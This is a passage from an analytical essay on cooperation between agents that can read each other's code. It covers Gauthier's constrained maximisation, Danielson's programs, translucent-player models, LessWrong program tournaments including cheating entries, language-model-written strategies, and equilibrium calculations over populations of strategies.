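A straightforward maximiser earns 3 from a constrained maximiser with probability *q* and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 2*q* on average. It always earns 1 from its own kind, so its overall average is 1 + 2*rq*. Constrained maximisation pays more when *rp* is greater than (1 − *r*)*q* + 2*rq*, which simplifies to (1 + *r*)*q*. Dividing both sides by *rq* gives the threshold:

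*p*/*q* > (1 + *r*)/*r*.

If half the population are constrained maximisers, *p* must be more than 3 times *q*. If only a tenth are, it must be more than 11 times *q*.

Rare cooperators need much better recognition because they meet fewer of their own kind and more exploiters. Out of 100 meetings in the second population, a constrained maximiser can expect 10 with other constrained maximisers and 90 with straightforward maximisers. It gains 10*p* points from the 10 meetings and loses 90*q* in the other 90. It also gives up the 20*q* points it could have gained by exploiting the 10 constrained maximisers. So it does better than a straightforward maximiser only if 10*p* exceeds 110*q*. In the first population there are 50 meetings of each kind, so 50*p* only has to exceed 150*q*.

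For constrained maximisation to pay, *p* has to be more than twice *q* even when nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, because an exploiter then has so many people to exploit. If nobody could tell the two dispositions apart, *p* and *q* would be equal and constrained maximisation would never pay.

An agent can often lower *q* by being more suspicious, but it will then turn away some cooperators too. The next table compares a loose test (*p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.2) with a strict one (*p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.04), assuming that all constrained maximisers use the same test.

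| | Loose test, *r* = 1/2 | Strict test, *r* = 1/2 | Loose test, *r* = 1/10 | Strict test, *r* = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximiser | 1.30 | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.014 |
| Straightforward maximiser | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.008 |

The strict test keeps constrained maximisers well ahead when they are common, though they miss some chances to cooperate. When they are rare, it keeps them only slightly ahead, but no other test keeps them ahead at all.

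The figure of 0.90 assumes that constrained maximisers keep cooperating even though they expect less than the 1 point that universal defection gives. By Gauthier's definition, they would stop. But when *r* is 1/10 and *p* is between 9 and 11 times *q*, cooperating still earns more than 1 point on average, so constrained maximisers would continue while straightforward maximisers earn more.

Gauthier's model also leaves out the case where one constrained maximiser recognises another and cooperates, but the other misjudges it and defects. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this accidental exploitation to the model and examines what values the recognition rates can take. With the standard payoffs, it doesn't hurt constrained maximisers on average. The exploiter earns 3 and the victim earns 0, for an average of 1.5, which is more than the 1 each would have earned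 from mutual defection. If each independently recognises the other with probability *s*, their average payoff is 1 + *s*, so *s* replaces *p* in the threshold. If the victim's payoff were lower, accidental exploitation could leave constrained maximisers worse off.

### Danielson's programs

Constrained maximisers face a more basic problem even when each knows the other's disposition. Each will cooperate if it expects the other to, but Mintoff points out that knowing this gives neither a reason to expect cooperation, so both could end up defecting. Defining a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with constrained maximisers would solve this, but the definition would be circular. Mintoff discusses Richmond Campbell's proposal to test for something else, such as whether the counterpart would return cooperation if it moved second and could see what the first player had done.

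FairBot avoids the deadlock through Löb's theorem. Danielson's *Artificial Morality* (1992) had already turned Gauthier's dispositions into programs and matched them against each other two decades before Barasz and colleagues described FairBot. Danielson wrote the programs in Prolog, a language for logical reasoning, and they could read and run one another's code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that if one program tries to copy its counterpart's move and the other tries to do the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both, and the programs may run forever without choosing. Danielson wrote an approximation of constrained maximisation that cooperates with its own copy, although it can't be paired with every possible program.

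Danielson thought Gauthier's constrained maximiser was too generous because it cooperates with unconditional cooperators, who would have cooperated anyway. Danielson's alternative, the reciprocal cooperator, cooperates only with those who cooperate conditionally. According to the encyclopedia, it does as well as a constrained maximiser against unconditional defectors, constrained maximisers and copies of itself, and it gains the extra point by defecting against unconditional cooperators. PrudentBot has the same advantage over FairBot.

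Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, illustrates the difference with two merchants, one who always sells at a fair price and one who does so only if the customer bargains. Philipps also sorts such rules into levels. The four first-level rules, which include Gauthier's, respond to what the counterpart does. The 16 second-level rules respond to the counterpart's first-level rule, and there are 65,536 rules at the third level. Danielson's rule exists only from the second level up because it must distinguish an unconditional cooperator from a constrained maximiser by their rules, since both may be about to cooperate.

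Gauthier replied that Danielson had created a "moral monster". Danielson answered that straightforward maximisers live off unconditional cooperators, so anyone who supports unconditional cooperators also supports their exploiters. A society of reciprocal cooperators, he argued, would push out both. Philipps compares this to a farmer who kills the rabbits in a field to starve the foxes, and objects that nobody would accept this policy if the rabbits were people.

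Philipps also doubts that Danielson's rule is always the more rational one. When two reciprocal cooperators meet, neither can safely commit to cooperating first, because each is ready to exploit a counterpart that cooperates regardless. Philipps suggests that players with the same rule should cooperate by default when the rule doesn't determine what to do, and notes that Danielson had proposed a narrower version of this default. Readiness to exploit has drawbacks in ordinary trade too. Haggling takes time, and department stores did well partly because customers could rely on the marked price.

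Danielson's case is weaker when programs can misidentify each other than when they read each other perfectly. Suppose a tenth of the population are unconditional cooperators and half are constrained maximisers. A reciprocal cooperator that correctly identifies 80% of the unconditional cooperators it meets gains 0.08 points per meeting, on average, by exploiting them. But if it mistakes a constrained maximiser for an unconditional cooperator, it prepares to defect, and if the constrained maximiser notices and defects too, both earn 1 instead of 2. If this happens with more than 16% of the constrained maximisers it meets, the losses exceed the gain.

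### Whether to act on a useful disposition

Even if the calculation favours constrained maximisation, someone who has adopted the disposition and convinced a counterpart to cooperate would still earn one more point by defecting. Gauthier at first held that it is rational to act on a disposition if the agent adopted it because they reasonably expected to benefit. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, rejects this, concluding that a disposition can be worth having even though it is irrational to act on it. If people are too translucent to bluff, they might also benefit from being truly disposed to carry out their threats, including one that would be fatal to carry out. It wouldn't follow that someone whose threat had failed should go ahead with it.

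Gauthier could reply that he never meant the "choice" of a disposition literally. In a passage that Mintoff quotes, he calls it a "heuristic device" for expressing the requirement that a rational disposition maximise utility. That helps with the worry that people can't change their characters at will. It doesn't answer Parfit, who can grant that the disposition maximises utility and still deny that each act it leads to is rational.

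The objection matters much less for an agent that submits a program, because once submitted, the program runs even if the agent would like to reconsider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise finds conditional strategies more convincing as designs for agents than as intentions formed during the game. But if an agent can rewrite itself after its counterpart has read it, its visible disposition is weak evidence of what it will do, and other agents would be right to treat it as a possible exploiter.

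### Disguise and detection

Straightforward maximisers benefit from looking like constrained maximisers because their average payoff, 1 + 2*rq*, rises with *q*. In the population where half are constrained maximisers using the loose test, if better disguises raise *q* from 0.2 to 0.35, the average payoff of straightforward maximisers rises from 1.20 to 1.35 and that of constrained maximisers falls from 1.30 to 1.225. The ratio of *p* to *q* drops from 4 to about 2.3, below the threshold of 3.

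Gauthier answered that constrained maximisers also have reason to get better at reading others, and that the whole arrangement works better as they do. But a straightforward maximiser that becomes 10 percentage points more likely to fool others gains 0.2*r* points per meeting, while a constrained maximiser that becomes 10 percentage points less likely to be fooled gains 0.1(1 − *r*). If the two improvements are equally hard to make, disguise gains more than detection once constrained maximisers make up more than a third of the population. Gauthier's reply is therefore weakest where cooperation is already common. How far mimics would then spread depends on how the population changes over time, but the rates an agent measures today may be out of date by the time its policy is in use.

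### When the other agents are choosing too

The calculation takes *r* as given. Mintoff objects that Gauthier treats other people's choices as responsive when an agent decides whether to cooperate, but as fixed when the agent decides which disposition to have. The appeal to a heuristic device doesn't remove the difficulty, since an agent judging which disposition maximises utility still has to assume something about the dispositions of others. Franssen similarly concludes that the argument works for a single rational actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers, but not for two rational actors who are both choosing their dispositions.

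Treating the choice of disposition as a game makes the problem clearer. With the loose test's rates of *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, the agent on the left earns:

| | Counterpart adopts constrained | Counterpart adopts straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent adopts constrained | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Agent adopts straightforward | 1.4 | 1 |

Each disposition is the best reply to itself, so the game has two equilibria in which both agents adopt the same disposition. The better one exists whenever *p* is more than twice *q*, and the worse one whenever there is any chance of exploitation. An agent should adopt constrained maximisation here if it thinks its counterpart is more than one-third likely to do the same. This threshold is the same as before, but *r* is now a belief about another agent who is also choosing a disposition.

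Even with Franssen's restriction, Gauthier's result applies directly to an agent that faces a population it can't influence, such as programs that other authors have already submitted. When the other authors are still deciding what to submit, the agent needs some reason to expect one equilibrium over the other, and the recognition rates alone don't provide it.

### Translucent players

Computer scientists have since developed a version of translucency that doesn't need dispositions. Standard game theory assumes that players are opaque, so that if one player switches strategy, the others carry on as before. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) let a player believe that its own switch might cause others to switch as well. In their example, two firms are each deciding whether to sue the other. Each discusses the decision behind closed doors but believes there is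 some chance that a plan to sue would leak and that the other firm would respond harshly. If the penalty multiplied by the chance of a leak is greater than the reward for suing, neither firm sues.

Halpern and Pass then ask which strategies are consistent with rationality when players think this way. Their condition, common counterfactual belief of rationality, requires that everyone is rational, that each player believes the others would still be rational if that player switched strategies, and so on through further levels of belief. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can meet this condition. A player may believe that its counterpart will cooperate, but would detect a switch to defection and rationally defect in return. The player then expects a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from switching.

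Capraro and Halpern's *Translucent Players* (2014) represents this belief as a probability, α. A player thinks that if it deviates from its intended strategy, the other player will detect the change with probability α and respond. Otherwise, the other player will follow its original plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that is sure its counterpart intends to cooperate expects 2 from cooperating. If it defects, it gets 3 if undetected and 1 if detected, so it expects 3(1 − α) + α = 3 − 2α. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when α is 1/2 or more.

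The player will usually be less sure than that. Suppose it assigns probability *b* to its counterpart intending to cooperate, and that a counterpart who intends to defect always does. Cooperating then yields 2*b*, while defecting yields *b*(3 − 2α) + (1 − *b*). Cooperating is at least as good when α is at least 1/(2*b*). If *b* is 0.8, α has to be 0.625 or higher. If *b* is below 0.5, defecting is better even when detection is certain. As in Gauthier's model, the fewer cooperators an agent expects, the more reliable detection has to be.

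*Translucent Players* (2016), the paper's later version, assumes that in social dilemmas with many players, each of the other players independently detects a deviation with probability α. Even a small α can make detection likely. With ten players and an α of 0.1, the chance that at least one of the other nine notices is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. Capraro and Halpern show that this assumption can explain several regularities in how people behave in social dilemma experiments.

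This approach avoids Parfit's objection, because a translucent player takes the action it expects to be best when it acts. But the player has to believe that its counterpart can detect a change of plan in time to respond. An acausal trader has no grounds for that belief, so its α is 0 and the model reduces to ordinary game theory.

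## Tournaments between programs that read each other

Whether PrudentBot beats FairBot depends on how many CooperateBots and protectors are in the population, and the shares in the earlier examples were invented. Since 2013, several contests have produced real populations by asking people to submit one program each without knowing which programs it would face. Few people entered, and most came from LessWrong, an internet forum whose members often discuss this theory. The contests are therefore better evidence of what goes wrong when people put the theory into practice than of how common each kind of program would be elsewhere.

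### The 2013 tournament

Alex Mennen ran the first contest on LessWrong in 2013. Entrants wrote a function in the programming language Scheme that received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return "C" or "D". Each program played every other program once, with the standard payoffs, and the highest total won half a bitcoin. A program that crashed or ran out of time got the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector. Mennen chose this rule so that nobody would gain by failing to answer or making an opponent fail.

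The three highest-scoring of the 21 entries ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. Margaret Sy's winning program defected 80% of the time, and the next two defected half the time. Glass, who credits the contest to Fallenstein rather than Mennen, takes this result as a sign of how thoroughly the programs that tried to analyze their opponents failed. But each pair of programs met only once, so luck mattered a lot. Three entrants submitted CooperateBots that behaved identically but scored 24, 26 and 28. When a participant reran the whole tournament 100 times, the three random programs fell to third, sixth and seventh place.

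| Entrant | How the program chose | Official score | Average over 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Defected at random half the time | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Defected at random half the time | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Copied opponents that passed a test, otherwise defected | 34 | 36.15 |
| BloodyShrimp | Ran opponents' code and tried to trick other simulators | 34 | 34.37 |
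| Quinn | Cooperated with CooperateBots, otherwise defected | 33 | 37.08 |

The two best programs in the reruns hardly cooperated. selbram had meant to write a conditional cooperator that copied its opponent's move if the opponent seemed to be simulating it properly. selbram expected many similar entries, but in the official run no opponent passed the test, so the program defected every time. Its score of 34 means seven of its 20 opponents cooperated with it anyway.

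Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that ran it twice would run out of time and lose a point. The delay gained Quinn nothing directly, but only first place won a prize, so lowering a rival's score could still help.

Average payoffs show why random programs did fairly well but were not the best choice. A program that cooperates with probability *c*, whatever it reads, averages 3 − *c* against an unconditional cooperator and 1 − *c* against an unconditional defector. Against an opponent that runs it once and copies the result, it averages 1 + *c*, because the trial run and the real move are independent. A program that usually defects can therefore cooperate by chance in the trial run and then defect against the copier in the real game.

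All three averages are linear in *c*, so in any mixture of these opponents, either always cooperating or always defecting does at least as well as randomising. Always cooperating beats always defecting only if copiers make up more than half the field. The reruns fit this pattern, as programs that defected more often averaged more points and randomising mostly added luck. The two programs that cooperated half the time averaged about 32.3, and Sy's, which cooperated a fifth of the time, averaged 34.95. Extending that line to a program that never cooperates gives about 36.8, close to what selbram's and Quinn's programs earned.

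### Why reading the code helped so little

FairBot's guarantees come from proofs, but many entrants had their programs run the opponent's code instead. This is unreliable against random opponents, and if the opponent does the same, program A runs program B, which runs A, and so on until the ten seconds are up. Entrants discussed a fix in which a program cooperates outright with some small probability and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the resulting move. Two such programs run each other until one cooperates outright, and every earlier level then copies that move. Glass notes that later theory by Oesterheld made this kind of simulation a robust route to program equilibrium.

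Ordinary programming errors also hurt some programs. An entrant called nshepperd submitted a variation on PrudentBot that crashed whenever it simulated a program containing Scheme's command for running code. It averaged 26.55, barely more than the CooperateBots. Another program searched its opponent's text for words such as "quine" and "eval" and would have cooperated with a one-line DefectBot, which contained none of them.

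A third of the entries were CooperateBots or programs that played randomly, so the more elaborate programs often met opponents that did not respond to them. Some entrants had put most of their effort into outwitting other elaborate programs. The choice of Scheme, which few people know well, probably increased the share of simple entries.

Entrants also had trouble predicting how many protectors there would be. The contest announcement included a protector as its sample program, and people discussing the contest beforehand mentioned many similar tests. One entrant simulated the strategies under discussion, found that CooperateBot did well against them, and submitted it. nshepperd considered exploiting CooperateBots but feared that protectors would retaliate, and regretted holding back when the tournament included three CooperateBots. Another entrant announced a protector but submitted a program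 that did roughly the opposite, treating cooperation with CooperateBot as a reason to defect.

Quinn's program cooperated with the three CooperateBots, giving up 1 point against each, to try to win over programs that tested for this. If it and selbram's program behaved in the reruns as they had in the official run, their averages imply that about seven of the other 17 programs cooperated with Quinn's and about five with selbram's. Two extra cooperators are worth 4 points, more than the 3 given up, so cooperating with the CooperateBots may have raised Quinn's score overall, although the two programs also differed in other ways.

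### Making simulation safe

tetronian2, another LessWrong member, ran a successor in 2014 that supplied simulation as a built-in operation. A program could run its opponent from any starting history it liked, with a time limit, but it could not see the opponent's source code. Groups that recognise each other by comparing texts were therefore impossible. Programs had five seconds per move, and each match lasted 100 rounds. In each round, a player earned 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. After every program had played every other, the lower-scoring half dropped out, and this continued until one program was left or the remaining programs tied. tetronian2 ran the whole procedure 1,000 times.

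Eleven programs took part, including one entered by mistake after its author had asked to replace it. In 963 of the 1,000 runs, the same three programs tied for first place: CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot. CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot also shared first place in five other runs, so they tied for first overall. All three programs simulated the opponent to find out whether it would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would.

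In ordinary game theory, two players who know which round is the last will both defect in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. One participant described a simple program that avoids this. It defects for the rest of the match once either player has defected. In round 98 it also simulates what its opponent will do in rounds 99 and 100, and it defects from then on if the simulation shows a defection or takes too long. Defecting only in the last round would otherwise gain an opponent 2 points. Against this program, such an opponent earns at most 3 points over the last three rounds, instead of the 9 it would have earned by cooperating. Two copies of the program can simulate each other without an infinite regress, because neither runs any simulations in rounds 99 and 100.

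Safe simulation clearly prevented some of the failures of 2013, but it may not explain much of the cooperation. SimHatingTitForTat ran no simulations and still had the second-highest average score in the first stage, though it never won. DavidMonRoBot's author thought that plain tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move, would have done about as well. Over 100 rounds, a program can learn how its opponent behaves by playing against it. An agent that meets each counterpart only once, or never, can't learn this way.

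More elaborate analysis didn't reliably help either. Pip, with almost 500 lines of code that sorted opponents into many types, never survived the first stage and always defected against its own copy. The elimination rule also rewarded beating a rival more than earning points. TatForTit won 32 runs by defecting just before the end of its matches with DavidMonRoBot, even when this could lower its own total.

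### Groups that agree in advance

lsusr organised *The Darwin Game* (2020) on the same forum. Entrants could read each other's code and were free to coordinate before submitting. In each turn of a match, each of the two programs chose a whole number from 0 to 5. If the numbers added up to 5 or less, each program earned its own number, and otherwise both earned nothing. Two cooperative programs could take turns choosing 2 and 3, for an average of 2.5 each. An aggressive program could keep choosing 3, which left its opponent with 2 at best.

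The tournament had 54 programs, including simple ones that lsusr added, such as one that always chose 0. Each program started with 100 copies, and its share of all points earned in one round became its share of the population in the next. Copies of the same program automatically earned 2.5 points each against one another, so an early lead tended to grow.

An entrant called Vanilla_cabs organised a group whose members would all submit versions of one program, CloneBot. Each copy would compare its opponent's code with its own and cooperate perfectly if the shared part matched. Against outsiders, it would become steadily greedier. From round 90, each member's own code would take over and the members would compete with each other. Ten people pledged to join, and eight submitted a CloneBot as agreed.

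One of the other two, Multicore, had joined to betray the group. The CloneBot check used a Python function that splits text into lines, and Multicore found a character that this function treats as a line break but Python does not. Multicore put that character inside a comment, so the program's text passed the check even though Python skipped the shared code and ran Multicore's own. The program got full cooperation from the CloneBots while cooperating with the outsiders they attacked.

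Tennenholtz's exact-copy program would not have had this weakness, because it compares the entire text. But the members wanted to compete after round 90, so each needed some code of its own, and the check had to allow for differences. In the game that inspired lsusr's, three members of a group similarly betrayed it, leaving too few loyal members for the group to survive. The rules of Glass's own tournaments forbid secret handshakes.

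In the official run of *The Darwin Game*, Multicore's program won and the CloneBots died out before their truce was due to end. A simple program by Insub, which ignored its opponents' code, came second. It started with 2, repeated the opponent's last number whenever the previous two numbers had added up to 5, and otherwise chose at random until they did. lsusr had earlier run the game twice with a faulty engine, and the CloneBots won one of those runs, so their failure in the official run is weak evidence about pre-arranged groups in general.

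The contest also showed that running an opponent's code can be dangerous. An entrant called Measure wrote a program that looked for any program simulating it and changed that program so that it would always choose 0. Only one entry, AbstractSpyTreeBot, was vulnerable to this attack, but another entrant, Multicore, feared hidden traps and simulated only programs with at most two opening parentheses. Only two programs met this condition, and Multicore had asked other people to submit both as helpers. Theoretical models of program games usually assume that a program can examine another without risk.

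The best strategy also changed as the population did. Early in an unofficial run of *The Darwin Game*, a program that always chose 2 did better than almost every other program. Many of its opponents always chose 3, and programs that resisted them by also choosing 3 earned nothing. One participant expected the program that always chose 2 to collapse once those opponents had died out, and suggested that yielding for a few rounds before switching strategy would have worked better.

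### Language models as authors

Language models can now write the programs, and an unfamiliar programming language is less likely to be an obstacle for them. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tested whether models could understand strategies written as code. Twelve models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, were given the Python code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator, which is essentially the protector's test.

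The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. GPT-4o mini was right 49% of the time when it answered immediately and 80% when it reasoned step by step. Much stronger models have come out since. The models did worse on strategies that used randomness, as the simulators of 2013 had. None of the strategies read their opponents' code, however, so the test did not include the circular reasoning that makes a match between two FairBots hard to analyse.

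Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. They told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. Each pair of agents played ten rounds of a game, saw each other's code and the results, and rewrote their programs, for ten versions in all. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing in two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in 2014 and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour.

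All three types of agent generally earned their highest average payoffs when paired with a cooperative agent, and the other two types exploited cooperative agents only moderately. Agents instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents.

The researchers measured how much the programs used their opponents' code by tracing where that code went inside each program and whether it affected the program's decisions. Programs used it most in the first version and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and moved towards variants of tit-for-tat. Yet the researchers also used GPT-4o as a judge, and it classified only 9.9% of the later programs as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous version. The model writing the programs was reading the opponent's code between games and building its response into the next program, so the program had less to analyse.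 This works only if the model will face the same opponent again.

In the population experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs between the three types to calculate how a mixed population would change if types that earned more than average became more common. In the Coin Game, the payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable, so the result depended on the starting shares. These calculations used ten runs per pairing with a single model. They also combined results from agents that had each adapted to one opponent, so they do not show how well a model could write one program to play against a group of opponents it had not seen.

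A program could instead send its opponent's code to a language model during the match and act on the model's summary. Glass suggests that a practical entrant would now do this. The Open-Strategy Dictator Game has a model interpret strategies written in plain English rather than code.

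## Populations whose members reason in the same way

Entrants in the 2013 tournament tried to guess how many CooperateBots and protectors they would face while the other entrants were making similar guesses about them. An author who expects many CooperateBots should submit PrudentBot to exploit them. But if every author expects this and acts on it, nobody submits a CooperateBot and the expectation is false. When the members of a population choose their policies with the population in mind, a belief about that population has to remain true if every member holds it and acts on it.

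### Shares that grow with payoffs

Evolutionary game theory has a version of this requirement that involves no reasoning. In its main model, replicator dynamics, types that earn more than average become more common. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2009) gives the discrete-time form, in which a type's next share is its current share times its payoff, divided by the population's average payoff.

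Gauthier's two dispositions are an example. With the loose test (*p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.2), if half the population are constrained maximisers, they earn 1.30 and straightforward maximisers earn 1.20, for an average of 1.25. The constrained share therefore rises to 0.5 × 1.30/1.25 = 52%. If only a tenth are constrained maximisers, they earn 0.90 while straightforward maximisers earn 1.04, and the constrained share falls from 10% to 8.8%. The two dispositions earn the same when the constrained share is one-third. Constrained maximisers take over if they start above that share and die out if they start below it.

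Harper points out that this calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. A type's share corresponds to the prior probability of a hypothesis, its payoff to how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence, and its new share to the posterior. An agent could therefore simulate the same process. It would start with a guess about what others will do, work out which policies would do well, and shift its belief towards those. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) models an agent that plans this way, simulating its own choice and its counterpart's before either acts.

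They also prove that, with ordinary expected payoffs, the process can count as Bayesian updating only if neither player has a dominant strategy. The choice between Gauthier's dispositions meets this condition, but the prisoner's dilemma does not. A different scoring rule, which uses the logarithms of the counterpart's probabilities, is Bayesian in every game and makes cooperation take over in the prisoner's dilemma. This is a poor reason to cooperate, because logarithms of probabilities are negative and so the extra point that defection earns counts against it. The same rule leads players whose interests coincide to mutual defection.

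### One equation with two readings

Glass expresses the requirement as an equation, *f* = softmax(*βAf*). Here *f* lists each strategy's share of the population, *A* is the payoff table, and *Af* gives each strategy's average payoff against that population. The softmax function converts these payoffs back into shares, with each strategy's share proportional to *e* raised to the power of *β* times its payoff. If *β* is zero, all strategies get equal shares. If *β* is very large, nearly the whole population uses the strategies with the highest payoff. A population satisfies the equation if softmax returns the same shares that were used to calculate the payoffs.

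When the model represents evolution, *f* describes real frequencies and *β* is the strength of selection. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) shows how this relates to replicator dynamics. If agents also experiment at random with worse actions, these dynamics come to rest exactly where a softmax equation holds.

When *f* is used as a model of reasoning, it is the belief that every author holds about the others. Authors with the same goals still differ privately, and *β* measures how much the payoffs they all calculate matter compared with those differences. Glass argues that *β* would be large for very capable authors, but finite as long as they differ at all.

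In the example with two dispositions, constrained maximisers earn 0.6*x* − 0.2 more than straightforward maximisers when their share is *x*. The equation becomes

*x* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*β*(0.6*x* − 0.2))).

The next table sets *β* to 20 and applies the right-hand side repeatedly, as an author might when thinking through what others will conclude.

| Rounds of reasoning | Starting from 50% constrained | Starting from 20% constrained |
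|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 16.8% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 12.1% |
| 3 | 99.97% | 7.2% |
| Limit | 99.97% | 2.4% |

Both limits reproduce themselves. A third solution, at 23.5%, is unstable, since a belief slightly above it rises to the high solution and a belief slightly below it falls to the low one. It lies below one-third because the two dispositions do equally well at one-third, so authors split evenly between them. An even split puts the share of constrained maximisers above one-third.

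With a smaller *β*, the starting point may not matter. Kianercy and Galstyan's formulas imply that this example has three solutions only when *β* is above about 15.6. At *β* = 5, the only solution is 80%. When authors respond more sharply to payoffs, only a few beliefs reproduce themselves, and which one the authors reach depends on the belief they started with. Glass therefore treats a search over many starting points as a search over priors.

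Reasoning in the same way does not by itself produce cooperation. If agents can't observe each other, cooperating always earns 1 point less than defecting, and the equation gives a share of cooperators of 1/(1 + *e*^*β*) wherever the reasoning starts. This share is 27% at *β* = 1 and 0.7% at *β* = 5.

### Nine strategies in plain English

Glass applied the equation to a tournament of the Open-Strategy Dictator Game. Each pair plays two rounds, and the players take turns deciding whether to split an endowment of 60 equally or keep all of it. An amount *v* is worth ln(1 + *v*) to whoever receives it, so a second 30 is worth less than the first.

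Over the two rounds, each player earns 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both take. If only one shares, the taker earns 7.55 and the sharer earns 3.43. These payoffs form a milder prisoner's dilemma than the standard payoffs do. Sharing lowers the sharer's earnings by 0.68 and raises the other player's by 3.43, about five times as much. With the standard payoffs, the other player gains only twice what the sharer loses.

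The nine strategies total roughly 500 words. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, read them in pairs and decided what each would do to each of the others and to a copy of itself, making 81 decisions.

| Strategy | Shares with | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Anyone who would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Conditional cooperators, but nobody who is generous to selfish strategies | 59.01 |
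| Chivalry | Anyone who would share with an unconditional cooperator | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | Strategies that reciprocate and withhold from those that would not | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | Strategies that seem cooperative or kind | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | Strategies whose copies would share with each other | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | Strategies whose decisions depend on the recipient in a non-trivial way | 52.86 |
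| Generous | Everyone | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 40.43 |

Mirror and the coalition finished with almost the same score. The coalition gained 3.38 points by taking from five strategies that Mirror shared with. Of the five, only Chivalry retaliated, and the coalition lost 3.43 points as a result.

Each of the bottom six strategies is weakly dominated by at least one other strategy, and none of the top three is dominated. Even so, an all-Selfish population is a Nash equilibrium, because every strategy earns 4.11 or less against Selfish. An all-Selfish population doesn't satisfy the softmax equation, which always gives every strategy some share. With every strategy present, the coalition earns more than Selfish.

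Two other models judged the same pairings. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of the 81 decisions and Claude Fable 5 with 78. The disputed decisions were all borderline, such as whether Anti-exploiter is too generous to selfish strategies.

Two copies of Mirror are harder to judge, because each shares if and only if the other would, and that rule is consistent with either both sharing or both taking. Mirror's text doesn't settle which happens, whereas the code and Löb's theorem settle the outcome for FairBot and its mirror image. The judge assumed that two copies would share because a reciprocal strategy is cooperative in nature, and Glass defends this as what the author probably intended. If the judge had decided that they take, Mirror would have lost 2.76 points from that match alone and dropped below both the coalition and Chivalry. The judges agreed with one another, which shows that they read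 such strategies alike but doesn't guarantee that unrelated authors would.

### Punishing or protecting unconditional cooperators

At *β* = 20, Glass ran the equation from 2,000 starting mixtures and found two stable populations:

- In the first, Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator each have a third of the population. Generous all but disappears, because two of the three take from it. This population formed from 79.6% of the starts.
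- In the second, Mirror has 30% and Chivalry 19%, while Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous have about 17% each. Chivalry punishes anyone who takes from Generous, and the coalition falls to 0.8%. This happened from the other 20.4% of starts.

The outcome depends largely on the conflict between the coalition and Chivalry, which punish each other. Their starting shares were enough to predict the result for 91% of starts. The protecting population wins only if Chivalry's initial share exceeds roughly 10% plus 1.3 times the coalition's. For example, if the coalition starts at 10%, Chivalry needs about 23%.

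Chivalry needs this lead because it earns less at first. When all nine strategies are equally common, the coalition averages 6.56 per match and Chivalry 6.41. With *β* at 20, this 0.15 gap makes the coalition about 20 times as common as Chivalry after a single step, so few protectors are left to retaliate.

Chivalry benefits when Conditional cooperator makes up a large part of the initial population, because Conditional cooperator shares with Chivalry while Chivalry takes from it. If this tips the population towards protection, Conditional cooperator then dies out.

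The 79.6% figure comes from drawing the starting mixtures uniformly from all possible ones. It is the probability of punishment only for an agent that has reason to weight its initial beliefs that way.

Protection also depends on the payoffs. Suppose its five main strategies are equally common and a few coalition members arrive. With the standard payoffs, the residents earn 2 each. A coalition member earns 2 from Mirror, 1 from Chivalry and 3 from each of the other three, for an average of 2.4, so the coalition spreads. With Glass's payoffs, a coalition member averages 6.72 and the residents average 6.87, so the coalition dies out. Glass shows that the threshold is a benefit of four times the cost, so protection would not sustain itself at the standard ratio of two.

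The two populations are almost equally good for their members, with total welfare only 0.3% lower under protection. But a coalition member and a protector disagree about which population to bring about, so when they meet, both take and each ends up with 4.11 instead of 6.87.

### Authors with different motives

Some authors may care about others' payoffs as well as their own. Glass gives each author a weight λ on the total welfare of both players and 1 − λ on its own payoff. If λ is above about 0.2, an author that considers only the direct effects of sharing would share even with strategies that never share back, because the recipient gains five times what the sharer loses.

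Once authors take each other's choices into account, altruism makes little difference to their strategies. Glass considered a population in which 40% of authors care only about their own payoff, 20% only about total welfare, and 40% about both. All three groups converged on the strategies of the punishing population, because mutual sharing benefits both players and so appeals to every type of author.

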